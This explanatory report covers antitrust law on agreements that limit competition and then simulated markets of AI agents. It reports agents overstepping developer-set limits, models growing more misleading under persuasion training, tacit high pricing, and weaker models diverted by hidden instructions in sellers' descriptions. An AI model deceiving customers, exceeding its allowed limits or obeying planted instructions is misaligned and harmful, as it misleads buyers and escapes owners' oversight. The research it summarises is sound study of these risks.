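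In that later case, *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the NCAA argued that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs, and offered no evidence on competitive balance. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that stopped the NCAA from limiting education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. The Court also rejected the NCAA's request for more lenient treatment because of its educational mission, and said the NCAA should take that argument to Congress. The players had not appealed against the remaining limits on pay, so the Court did not rule on those.

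### Pay caps with and without a union

Professional leagues don't have to prove that their salary caps even out results, and the evidence that caps do this is weak. US labour law encourages employers and unions to bargain over pay, and the deals they reach often restrict competition for workers. Courts therefore shield these deals from antitrust law under the labour exemption.

Under the test from *Mackey v. NFL* (1976), the antitrust exemption applies if a limit mainly affects the two sides that bargained, concerns pay, hours or working conditions, and results from genuine bargaining. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended the exemption to a fixed wage that NFL owners had imposed on practice-squad players after talks broke down. Players can try to end the protection by dissolving their union, as NFL players did in 2011 so they could sue the league.

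College athletes have no union to bargain for them. In June 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of *House v. NCAA*, under which the NCAA and its largest conferences agreed to pay about $2.8 billion to current and former athletes. Colleges may now pay players directly, up to a cap of about $20.5 million per college in the first year. The Justice Department had told the judge that the cap was still a limit set by competitors without collective bargaining. The labour exemption does not cover the college cap, so it is more exposed to a future lawsuit than the NFL's salary cap.

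### Colleges that agreed not to bid for students

Colleges also compete for students. From the 1950s, the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to base financial aid only on need. When more than one of them admitted the same student, they met to agree on how much the family should pay. Without the pact, they might have bid for the best students with merit scholarships. If they had matched each other's bids, each college would have enrolled much the same students, but those students would have received more money.

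In 1991 the Justice Department sued MIT and the Ivy League universities over their pact not to use scholarships to bid for top students. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial. The colleges argued that the money they saved could pay for poorer students. The trial judge ruled the pact unlawful after an abbreviated review. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court ordered a full hearing to consider whether the pact gave poorer students more choice and improved education by making the student body more diverse. The government then settled with MIT, so no court decided whether those benefits outweighed the lost scholarships.

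In 1994, Congress passed an exemption that let colleges agree on common principles for need-based aid if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. The exemption expired in 2022. That year, former students sued a group of colleges, eventually 17, alleging that some had favoured wealthy applicants and so had never qualified for the exemption. Twelve of the colleges have agreed to pay about $320 million in total to settle.

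### Clean sport and the Super League

European Union law gives more weight to aims other than competition. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their bans for taking the steroid nandrolone, arguing that the permitted level was so low that an innocent athlete could exceed it by eating certain meat. The EU's Court of Justice held that anti-doping rules are subject to competition law, but that a sport may restrict competition if the restriction is inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. The court accepted fair contests and athletes' health as legitimate aims, and found that the swimmers had not shown that the rules were excessive.

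The court narrowed that defence in its 2023 judgment on the European Super League. Twelve leading football clubs had announced the breakaway competition in 2021, and football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, had threatened to exclude participating clubs and players. The court accepted that a governing body may require new competitions to get its approval, but it found that FIFA and UEFA had no clear and fair criteria for giving it, so they could use their power to shut out rivals. A governing body in Europe therefore cannot assume that the sport's interests justify a ban on those who leave, like the PGA Tour's ban on golfers who joined LIV Golf.

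The court also said that the *Meca-Medina* defence does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Such agreements need a separate exemption, which requires, among other things, that the agreement produce economic benefits and give consumers a fair share of them.

### Car makers and clean exhaust

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for limiting a contest that benefited the public. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car that uses more fluid can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills. Each company then knew its rivals would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology was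 available. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

People who breathe exhaust fumes would have benefited if the firms had competed on tank size, and they had no part in the agreement. The firms could still have described that competition as an arms race, since larger tanks take up space and might not have changed anyone's market share. The Commission did accept a common design for the opening through which drivers refill the tank, because that did not limit how well any car could perform.

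### Should the law exempt pacts that end wasteful races?

Sabin sets out the economic case for exempting some agreements to limit competition. Such agreements could free resources wasted in contests such as bidding for star players or advertising against rivals, and agreements among colleges could also make college more affordable for poorer students. A blanket ban would preserve the waste along with the useful competition.

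One objection is that any cartel can claim to be limiting a pointless contest. A shop in a price war may see its discounts as pointless because its rival matches them. Competitors know far more than a judge about what their rivalry achieves, and they have a reason to leave out how it helps customers. Sabin recognises this danger and suggests that regulation by impartial and accountable bodies may sometimes be better than self-regulation, though government control of media content, for example, would bring its own problems.

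US law allows limits that a government sets. Companies that each obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another, and since a 1961 Supreme Court ruling they have generally been free to lobby together for such a statute. A legislature can also hear from the people whom a private agreement would leave out, although it may listen more closely to the industry.

### Can AI companies agree to slow down?

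On 12 September 2026, the head of the AI developer Anthropic called for the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety work needs time to catch up, partly because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. He proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and admits that some of this coordination is "legally challenging". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, a footnote mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. The agreed limits could cover the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.

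AI companies have described their position much as Schelling's hockey players did. A Lawfare article from June 2026 quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". Its author had argued in March that fear of antitrust action discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and the article asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

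An agreement to limit the pace of development is legally riskier than joint research. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output and condemn it per se, and then the safety argument would probably not save it. Companies that invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable would be in a much stronger position. A US law guarantees that joint research will be reviewed under the rule of reason, but this protection generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what the members research on their own.

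The first lawsuit came within a week. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, seeking an injunction and three times their losses. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint contains no leaked documents.

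The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, since endorsing the same idea in public is not necessarily an agreement. But under *Professional Engineers* they do not have to claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Stan notes that the complaint does not do so.

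The request for an antitrust waiver has met resistance in Washington, where lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Critics on the left and right share this concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies such as Anthropic from newcomers.

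The car makers' case supports these critics, since that cartel also slowed technical progress. But cleaner exhaust helped people outside the market, whereas faster AI development may endanger them. If Amodei is right about the danger, a slowdown could benefit the public even though customers would wait longer for better models. A US waiver would not settle whether a pact was lawful in Europe, however. If EU courts decided that the pact's object was to restrict competition, the companies could not rely on *Meca-Medina* and would have to meet the stricter conditions for an exemption.

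A lawful pact would also need a way to check compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by SALT, but a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company. Anthropic has committed to this on its own, a step that Holland & Knight notes requires no coordination between competitors.

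In September, Amodei argued that because laws take time, companies should work together on standards in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, concentrates on legislation. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress imposed those limits, companies would not need to agree on them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so he may still oppose a bill.

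## What happens when AI agents compete without limits?

In simulated markets, AI agents have bid down the price of their own work, become more deceptive to persuade others, and undercut one another until most went bankrupt. Other agents barely competed and kept prices high without any agreement. The outcome often depended on which AI model ran the agents and how much of their rivals' behaviour they could see.

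### Bidding for work

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AI-Work, a simulated marketplace for freelance jobs. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or spends the round training, which improves its later work. The platform picks winners by price and reputation, with a small random element. Without the random element, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 out of 1 must bid about 65% of the client's budget to match a rival that has a reputation of 0.8 and bids the full budget.

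Eight language models competed for jobs over 100 rounds, with 16 jobs in each. GPT-OSS-120B gained the largest market share, 15%, and earned $727, with winning bids that averaged 55% of clients' budgets. GPT-5 earned almost as much, $703, with 14.2% of the market and winning bids that averaged 74% of budgets.

When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut them. Winning bids averaged 61% of clients' budgets, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret, and they fell under every variation of the rules tested. Agents also trained less in the main experiment, though this effect was weaker in other versions.

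An agent paid a fixed fee earns the same however well it does the job. Linking pay to quality encouraged training and raised clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. Chiu and colleagues suggest that fixed fees also speed up the fall in wages, but their comparison of payment methods did not measure wages.

Agents prompted to assess their own ability, study their rivals and plan ahead won an average market share of 14.3%, against 9.7% for agents that used the same model with a standard prompt. Market shares add up to 100%, so the average share could not rise if every owner adopted the prompt, just as tailored suits give Frank's job candidates no advantage over each other when they all wear one.

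An AI agent can do many jobs at once, which lets the agents with the best reputations take much of the work. Chiu and colleagues tested this with 100 agents that chose their actions at random and did not use language models. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same and close to 1 if one gets everything. It fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build reputations in different specialities. A cap on jobs per agent would also spread the work, but some clients would have to settle for a less reputable agent.

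*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) found similar concentration among models that answer factual questions. Simulated users gradually favoured models that had answered them correctly before. In one run, the most accurate of seven models received 58% of the questions, twice what it would have received if questions had been divided in proportion to test scores. The simulation had only ten users, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how large it would be elsewhere.

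### Answering first

In the job market, agents competed on price and reputation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, found that speed could matter more than price or quality. In its simulation, some agents shop on behalf of customers while others represent restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one.

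Customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13% of the time).

The researchers think the agents were satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable offer. This saves the customer's agent effort, but it can start a positional contest among sellers. Suppose one restaurant answers in three seconds and another in two. The second gets most of the orders even if its food costs more, so the first has a reason to answer in one second, and the race continues as it does among stock traders. The simulation did not include such a race, because the businesses could not learn from earlier sales or invest in faster systems.

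The shopping agents made worse decisions when they had more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list.

Some businesses in the simulation also advertised fake awards or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often diverted all payments by weaker models such as GPT-4o.

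### Learning to persuade

Bansal and colleagues wrote the deceptive descriptions themselves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models would become deceptive on their own if training rewarded them for winning customers, votes or attention. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, political candidate or news story, each model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Training then reinforced the message the majority preferred.

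The table shows results for models that were also trained to predict readers' comments. Another model, GPT-4o, classified messages as misleading or not, and people checked its accuracy.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Selling products | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
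| Election campaigns | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Election campaigns | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. In one example, a trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen on social media.

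The training also made Llama's sales pitches more persuasive to real people, who preferred them in 56% of 925 comparisons. The experiment does not isolate competition as the cause of the deception, because a company with no rivals could also train a model to persuade customers and might get the same false claims. Rivalry adds pressure because honest sellers lose customers to those who exaggerate. If all sellers exaggerate equally, their market shares return to where they were, but buyers are worse informed.

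### Price wars

Agents can also harm themselves by competing. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five sellers, all run by the same model, set prices for an identical product over 365 simulated days. Each customer compared a few sellers and bought from the cheapest, and a seller that ran out of cash left the market for good.

When customers compared three sellers, 87% of the sellers run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt after cutting prices below cost. Customers benefited only temporarily, because prices rose to about three and a half times cost once few sellers were left. None of the sellers run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they charged about twice cost. Each figure comes from only three runs.

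Letting customers compare all five sellers made the price wars worse. The researchers then told some or all of the sellers to keep their prices above cost, whatever their rivals did. When customers compared three sellers, giving this instruction to all five Gemini sellers cut the bankruptcy rate to 7%. When customers compared all five, with every model at least 65% of sellers still failed. The instruction can prevent a collapse, but real companies that agreed to give it to their agents would be fixing a minimum price.

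### When agents barely compete

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem. In its basic market, two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. In theory, each should undercut the other until the price is close to cost, and most ordinary pricing algorithms eventually reach that level.

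Language-model agents did not always do so. Some read the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every period. When two of these competed, customers kept only 15% of the surplus, the value that trade creates beyond the cost of the product. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, and customers in those markets kept 95%.

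To find out what kept prices high, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with two somewhat different products. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

One run shows how prices can rise without communication. A language-model agent competed against a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the agent charged exactly what the program charged, so the two split the customers. The program counted its share as a sale and raised its price again. Both reached the highest permitted price in period 21 and stayed there.

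Agents that kept prices high often wrote in their reasoning that a price cut might lead the rival to cut its prices too, and they sometimes turned down a profitable cut for that reason. Bichler and colleagues warn that this written reasoning may not reveal what drives a decision. They also avoid the word "collusion", which has a specific meaning in competition law.

Even without coordinating, AI agents may charge too much because they bargain badly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 laboratory experiment with AI agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and 11 sellers made offers to one another, and theory predicted six trades per round at $2. GPT-5.4 agents made only two to four trades and achieved 36% to 67% of the possible gains, because they kept improving their offers by one cent instead of accepting a deal. The smaller GPT-5.4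 mini achieved 91% of the gains by the last round, but its average price was still $2.13, compared with $2.03 for the human traders.

The model alone does not determine how hard agents compete. Gemini 3 Flash sellers bankrupted one another in Karten and colleagues' market. But in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four sellers using the same model all charged the highest permitted price from period 74 onwards. The two markets differed in many ways, including what the agents saw and whether they had to buy stock and pay overheads.

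### How a limit can help agents collude

Suppose two sellers charge a high price and each makes a profit of 50 a day. If one cuts its price slightly, it takes nearly all the customers and earns about 100 a day until the other responds. If the other responds after one day and starts a ten-day price war in which neither makes a profit, the seller that cut its price gains about 50 and then loses 500. If the other takes 20 days to respond, the seller that cut its price gains about 1,000 before losing 500. High prices are therefore easier to sustain when sellers can see each other's prices and react quickly, as AI agents can.

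A limit meant to soften a contest can make it easier for agents to keep prices high. A minimum price gives them an obvious price to settle on. A rule that makes agents publish their bids or prices, so that others can check compliance, also helps them notice when a rival cuts its price. A cap on how many customers each agent may serve can remove the reason to cut prices. If each of two sellers may serve only half the market, a seller that already serves its half gains no customers by charging less. A cap meant to stop one agent from dominating AI-Work could therefore keep prices high in a market with few sellers.

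Slowing agents' reactions can have the opposite effect. If sellers could change their prices only once every 20 days, and on different dates, the first to cut its price would keep the extra customers for longer.

High prices can arise despite secrecy, and disclosure does not always cause them. In one run, Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price from one of the two agents. That agent still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the other agent kept returning to a high price. In AI-Work, revealing the winning bids led agents to bid less.

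### How AI contestants differ from people

AI makes many kinds of effort cheaper, but rivals may still spend just as much competing. In the Tullock contest for a prize of 100, two equal rivals spend 25 each, whatever a unit of effort costs. If AI cuts that cost to a tenth, each buys ten times as much effort and their odds stay the same. Whoever has to read the extra bids, advertisements or applications also has more work, as research funders found when AI helped some scientists submit dozens of proposals a year.

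An owner can also enter the same contest many times. In a second simulation by Karten and colleagues, one dishonest seller of used cars controlled several of the market's 12 seller identities. The seller dropped any identity whose reputation fell too low and created a new one. With three identities, the seller took less than 5% of sales revenue, and with nine, 10% to 17%. A cap on each contestant does little if nobody can tell which contestants belong to the same owner.

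Agents can also compete around the clock and respond within seconds. In the Tullock example, rivals raise their spending from 1 each to almost 25 each in four rounds of replies. This would take about four years for companies that set their budgets once a year, but only four minutes for agents that revised their spending every minute. The agents' owners probably wouldn't notice until it had already happened.

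Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas human competitors make different ones. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, the share of sellers that went bankrupt ranged from 0% to 87%, depending on the model. If most sellers in a real market chose the same model, the market's stability could depend on how that model behaves. Each simulated market used only one model, so the results do not show how much mixing models would help.

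### From simulations to real markets

These markets are much simpler than real ones. The sellers in the pricing experiments cannot improve their product, for example, and no owner steps in when an agent loses money. A real shopkeeper would probably stop an agent from selling below cost long before it went bankrupt. Chiu and colleagues say that AI-Work identifies mechanisms and should not be used for numerical forecasts.

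Current models may also be so bad at business that their behaviour is a poor guide to how later ones will act. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, tested 11 leading models in a market where customers' preferences were hidden and demand could change suddenly. Even the best earned less than a third of the profit that was possible with hindsight. The models that won the most customers often did not make the most money. More capable agents might avoid ruinous price wars, but they might also be better at keeping prices high.

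Evidence from real markets supports parts of this picture. Automated traders on the London Stock Exchange race one another over microseconds, but the programs studied date from 2015, before today's language models. Chiu and colleagues cite research that found open auctions lower pay for human freelancers, as they did for the AI agents.

Bichler and colleagues report that software companies already offer pricing agents that connect to a shop's catalogue and stock records and prepare price changes for a person to approve. That person could stop a price war, but could also approve a high price without knowing that the rival's agent had settled on the same one. A regulator would need records of individual transactions to distinguish a steady high price from repeated cycles of undercutting, because both can produce the same average price.

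## What limits can platforms place on competing AI agents?

An online platform could limit how often agents act, how much they spend, or how many one owner can run. These limits work only if the platform can measure what it restricts, and for most of them, it must also know which agents share an owner. Some platforms already restrict ticket-buying software and outside shopping agents, but most limits on competition between AI agents are still proposals.

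### How a platform resembles a league

A platform, like a sports league, decides who may compete, writes the rules and can exclude anyone who breaks them. It can also monitor more of what competitors do than a league can. The FIA needs months to audit Formula One teams' spending, whereas a marketplace records every bid and price change as it happens.

A platform can enforce many limits automatically. If each agent may bid ten times a day, the platform's software can reject the eleventh bid. This is safer than relying on an instruction in the agent's prompt, because AI agents in several 2026 tests went beyond the limits their developers had set.

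But a platform may have interests that most leagues do not. It can run its own agents, and then it writes the rules for its competitors. It may also earn money from each sale, bid or advertisement, and would then profit from the activity that a limit would reduce, as stock exchanges profit from traders' race for speed.

Leaving a platform is also easier than leaving a league. A golfer who joined LIV Golf lost his place on the PGA Tour, but an agent can offer the same product on ten marketplaces at once and do most of its business on the one with the loosest rules.

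### Slowing agents down

A platform could let each seller's agent change its price only once an hour. A price war that would take four minutes if agents reacted every minute would then take four hours. That gives the agents' owners time to notice. To enforce this, the platform only has to count price changes. An owner could get around the limit by opening several accounts that take turns cutting the price.

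Limiting how often agents act doesn't stop them from racing to act first. To prevent this race, the platform could collect sellers' offers for a few seconds and show them to the buyer's agent together. A restaurant that answers in one second would then have no advantage over one that answers in three. The platform would also need to shuffle the offers, in case the buyer's agent takes the first acceptable one. If it does, shuffling turns the race into a lottery, and an owner could improve their odds by submitting the same offer from several accounts.

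Batching also delays new prices, as it does in share trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading rules from early auctions to AI agents, cites a European regulator's finding that 99.9% of orders in Europe's periodic share auctions took their prices from other markets. A marketplace that batched offers while its rivals traded continuously might depend on their prices in the same way. Aldridge is affiliated with a company developing a trading system without batches, but the regulator's figure does not depend on her models.

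### Budgets for computing and money

A platform can cap the computing power that agents use if they run on its machines. Kaggle, a website that hosts AI competitions, does this for the ARC Prize, a contest in solving puzzles that people find easy. In 2025 each entry could run for up to 12 hours on Kaggle's computers, without internet access, so it could not use a larger model elsewhere. The limit did not cover the computing that teams used beforehand to train their models, so a team with more money could still prepare better.

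Most marketplaces cannot set such a limit because outside agents run on computers the marketplaces don't control. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon sees only the resulting clicks, which look the same whether the servers took a second or an hour to compute them.

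A platform can measure money more easily when bids and payments pass through it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which each user's agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time or data.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and both need one day on a computer that is free on Monday and Tuesday. One is in a hurry and pays 70 for Monday, while the other pays 10 for Tuesday. The first prefers Monday with 30 credits left to Tuesday with 90, and the second prefers the reverse. This outcome is fair by the standard that Tomašev and colleagues take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, because neither user wants to swap.

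Tomašev and colleagues warn that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, much as a better Formula One team learns more from each hour in the wind tunnel. Owners could also buy other users' credits with ordinary money. To prevent this, the platform would have to block credit transfers, and even then an owner could pay another user to bid on the owner's behalf.

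### One owner with ten copies

An AI agent is easy to copy, so a cap on each agent may not limit its owner at all. Suppose two owners compete for a contract worth 100, and each agent may spend at most 1. As in the Tullock contest, each owner's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Owner B runs ten copies of its agent, and owner A then responds.

| | A's agents | B's agents | A's chance of winning | A's expected net gain | B's expected net gain |
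|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent each | 1 | 1 | 50% | 49 | 49 |
| B runs ten copies | 1 | 10 | 9% | 8.1 | 80.9 |
| A responds with 22 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46.8 | 21.3 |
| Neither gains by changing | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

Every agent obeys the cap, but each owner still spends 25, the same as with no cap. The platform also has to handle 50 agents instead of two. If the cap of 1 applied to each owner's total, both would keep their gain of 49.

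To enforce a cap per owner, the platform has to know who owns each agent. Tomašev and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human. One system, BrightID, relies on a person's connections to people it has already verified. Another, Worldcoin, scans the person's iris.

These systems can stop someone from inventing identities but not from renting them from real people. Suppose that in the example each owner has one identity and can rent more at 4 each. Each owner then runs five agents instead of 25, but their spending falls only from 25 to 21 because most of it now goes on rent. A second agent would raise an owner's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, so both owners stop at one agent only if an extra identity costs more than about 15.7, a threshold that rises with the value of the contract.

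The platform also has to decide who counts as an agent's owner. If one company runs shopping agents for a million customers, a limit of one agent per customer does not restrict the company. A limit of one agent per company would shut out nearly all those customers.

### Fees and handicaps

A flat fee for each bid avoids the copying problem, because ten agents that each bid once pay the same total as one agent that bids ten times. But if each agent's first few bids are free, an owner can get more free bids by making copies. Owners may also respond to the fee by putting more work into each bid, or by finding clients on the platform and making the deal elsewhere.

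Like a tax on effort, a fee for each bid saves the contestants money overall only if the revenue comes back to them or pays for something they value. A platform that keeps the fees has a reason to encourage more bids than its clients need. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, has charged for proposals since 2019. Such a charge can discourage careless bids, but it also gives the platform income from bids that fail.

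A handicap depends even more on reliably identifying each agent. Suppose a platform treats a newcomer's $100 price as if it were $90. The owner of a successful agent could retire it and register the same software as a newcomer. A Formula One team cannot do this cheaply, because it would have to enter the championship again as a new team. The platform would also have to decide whether an agent that switches to a better AI model keeps its record.

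### Laws against ticket bots

Ticket sellers have long faced the copying problem. They often limit how many tickets each customer may buy, and brokers use software and multiple accounts to buy more. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around the technical controls that sellers use to enforce their limits, but it doesn't ban automated buying as such.

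The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases under the BOTS Act in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers, alleging that they had opened accounts in the names of friends, relatives and invented people. The brokers agreed to penalties of about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

A platform may also lack a reason to enforce its own limit. In 2025 the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits and then earned more fees when the brokers resold the tickets.

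### Amazon and outside shopping agents

Amazon's terms ban AI agents that it has not authorised. It sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity presented its Comet browser as Chrome while Comet's agent shopped in customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, the judge treated a customer's permission and Amazon's as separate requirements.

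The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, which apply to whoever accesses a computer. The court held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

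The ruling leaves platforms with other ways to control agents. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and that the decision concerned an agent running on the shopper's own machine. The court did not decide whether an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers would count as the user's tool.

In September Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage.

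Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed part of the complaint on 1 December but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

Amazon's ban excludes agents altogether instead of limiting how hard they compete. But the dispute also affects milder limits, because a platform can't count an agent's bids or charge it a fee if it can't tell the agent from a person using Chrome.

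### Designing the rules before the agents arrive

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, focuses on the systems themselves. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that this focus may not be enough if the market rewards undesirable behaviour. An agent that isn't told to compete on speed may still learn to do so if the fastest order wins.

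Inverso and colleagues want designers to describe a market's rules mathematically before agents use it. Designers could then prove, for example, that a round never ends with an unmatched buyer and seller who could trade with each other. Such a proof covers every case the model allows, whereas simulations only sample them. But a proof about the rules cannot show that agents will not collude or exploit the rules, because that also depends on how the agents behave. This is a position paper and does not test a new market.

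Aldridge points out that existing technical standards help agents connect to tools, make payments and identify themselves, but don't determine who gets a scarce item that several agents want. In one possible answer, which Aldridge also developed, each agent reports how much its user cares about features such as price or battery life, and a central program then assigns the products. Agents can't outbid one another, but they can still gain by misreporting what their users want.

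This method also works poorly when the agents all want the same thing. In one of Aldridge's examples, three agents rank three products in the same order. Each of the six possible assignments leaves at least one agent worse off than it would be, on average, under a random draw. The program can detect this problem in advance but cannot fix it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for a whole economy of agents. Agents would carry digital credentials that regulators could revoke, and the law might ban deals with unregistered agents. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity in the market. A second automated layer could then freeze an account or a transaction while it gathered evidence, and people would review only the hardest cases. Automatic freezes could stop an escalation within seconds, but they could also suspend an honest business before a person had looked at the evidence.

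Tomašev and colleagues also discuss separating agent markets from the ordinary economy, so that a crash in one does not spread to the other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which builds on their proposal, acknowledges that a fully sealed market would be safest but that agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world. It recommends starting with narrow, well-defined uses. Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest small trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. Neither paper reports results from such a trial.

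### Who benefits from the limits?

A platform can use a limit to protect itself from competitors. Perplexity says Amazon objects to AI agents because they do not see its advertising, The Indian Express reports. Perplexity also argues that the ban is meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* reports that Amazon had recently become a major investor in OpenAI, which is also interested in online shopping.

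Amazon's security concerns may still be valid despite these interests. Amazon also says that businesses should be able to decide whether to deal with outside agents, as restaurants decide whether to work with delivery apps. But a customer cannot easily tell whether a ban protects their account or the platform's advertising income. A platform could publish clear criteria for admitting agents, much as EU law expects football's governing bodies to do for new competitions. It could also apply the criteria to its own agents and let an outside body hear appeals.

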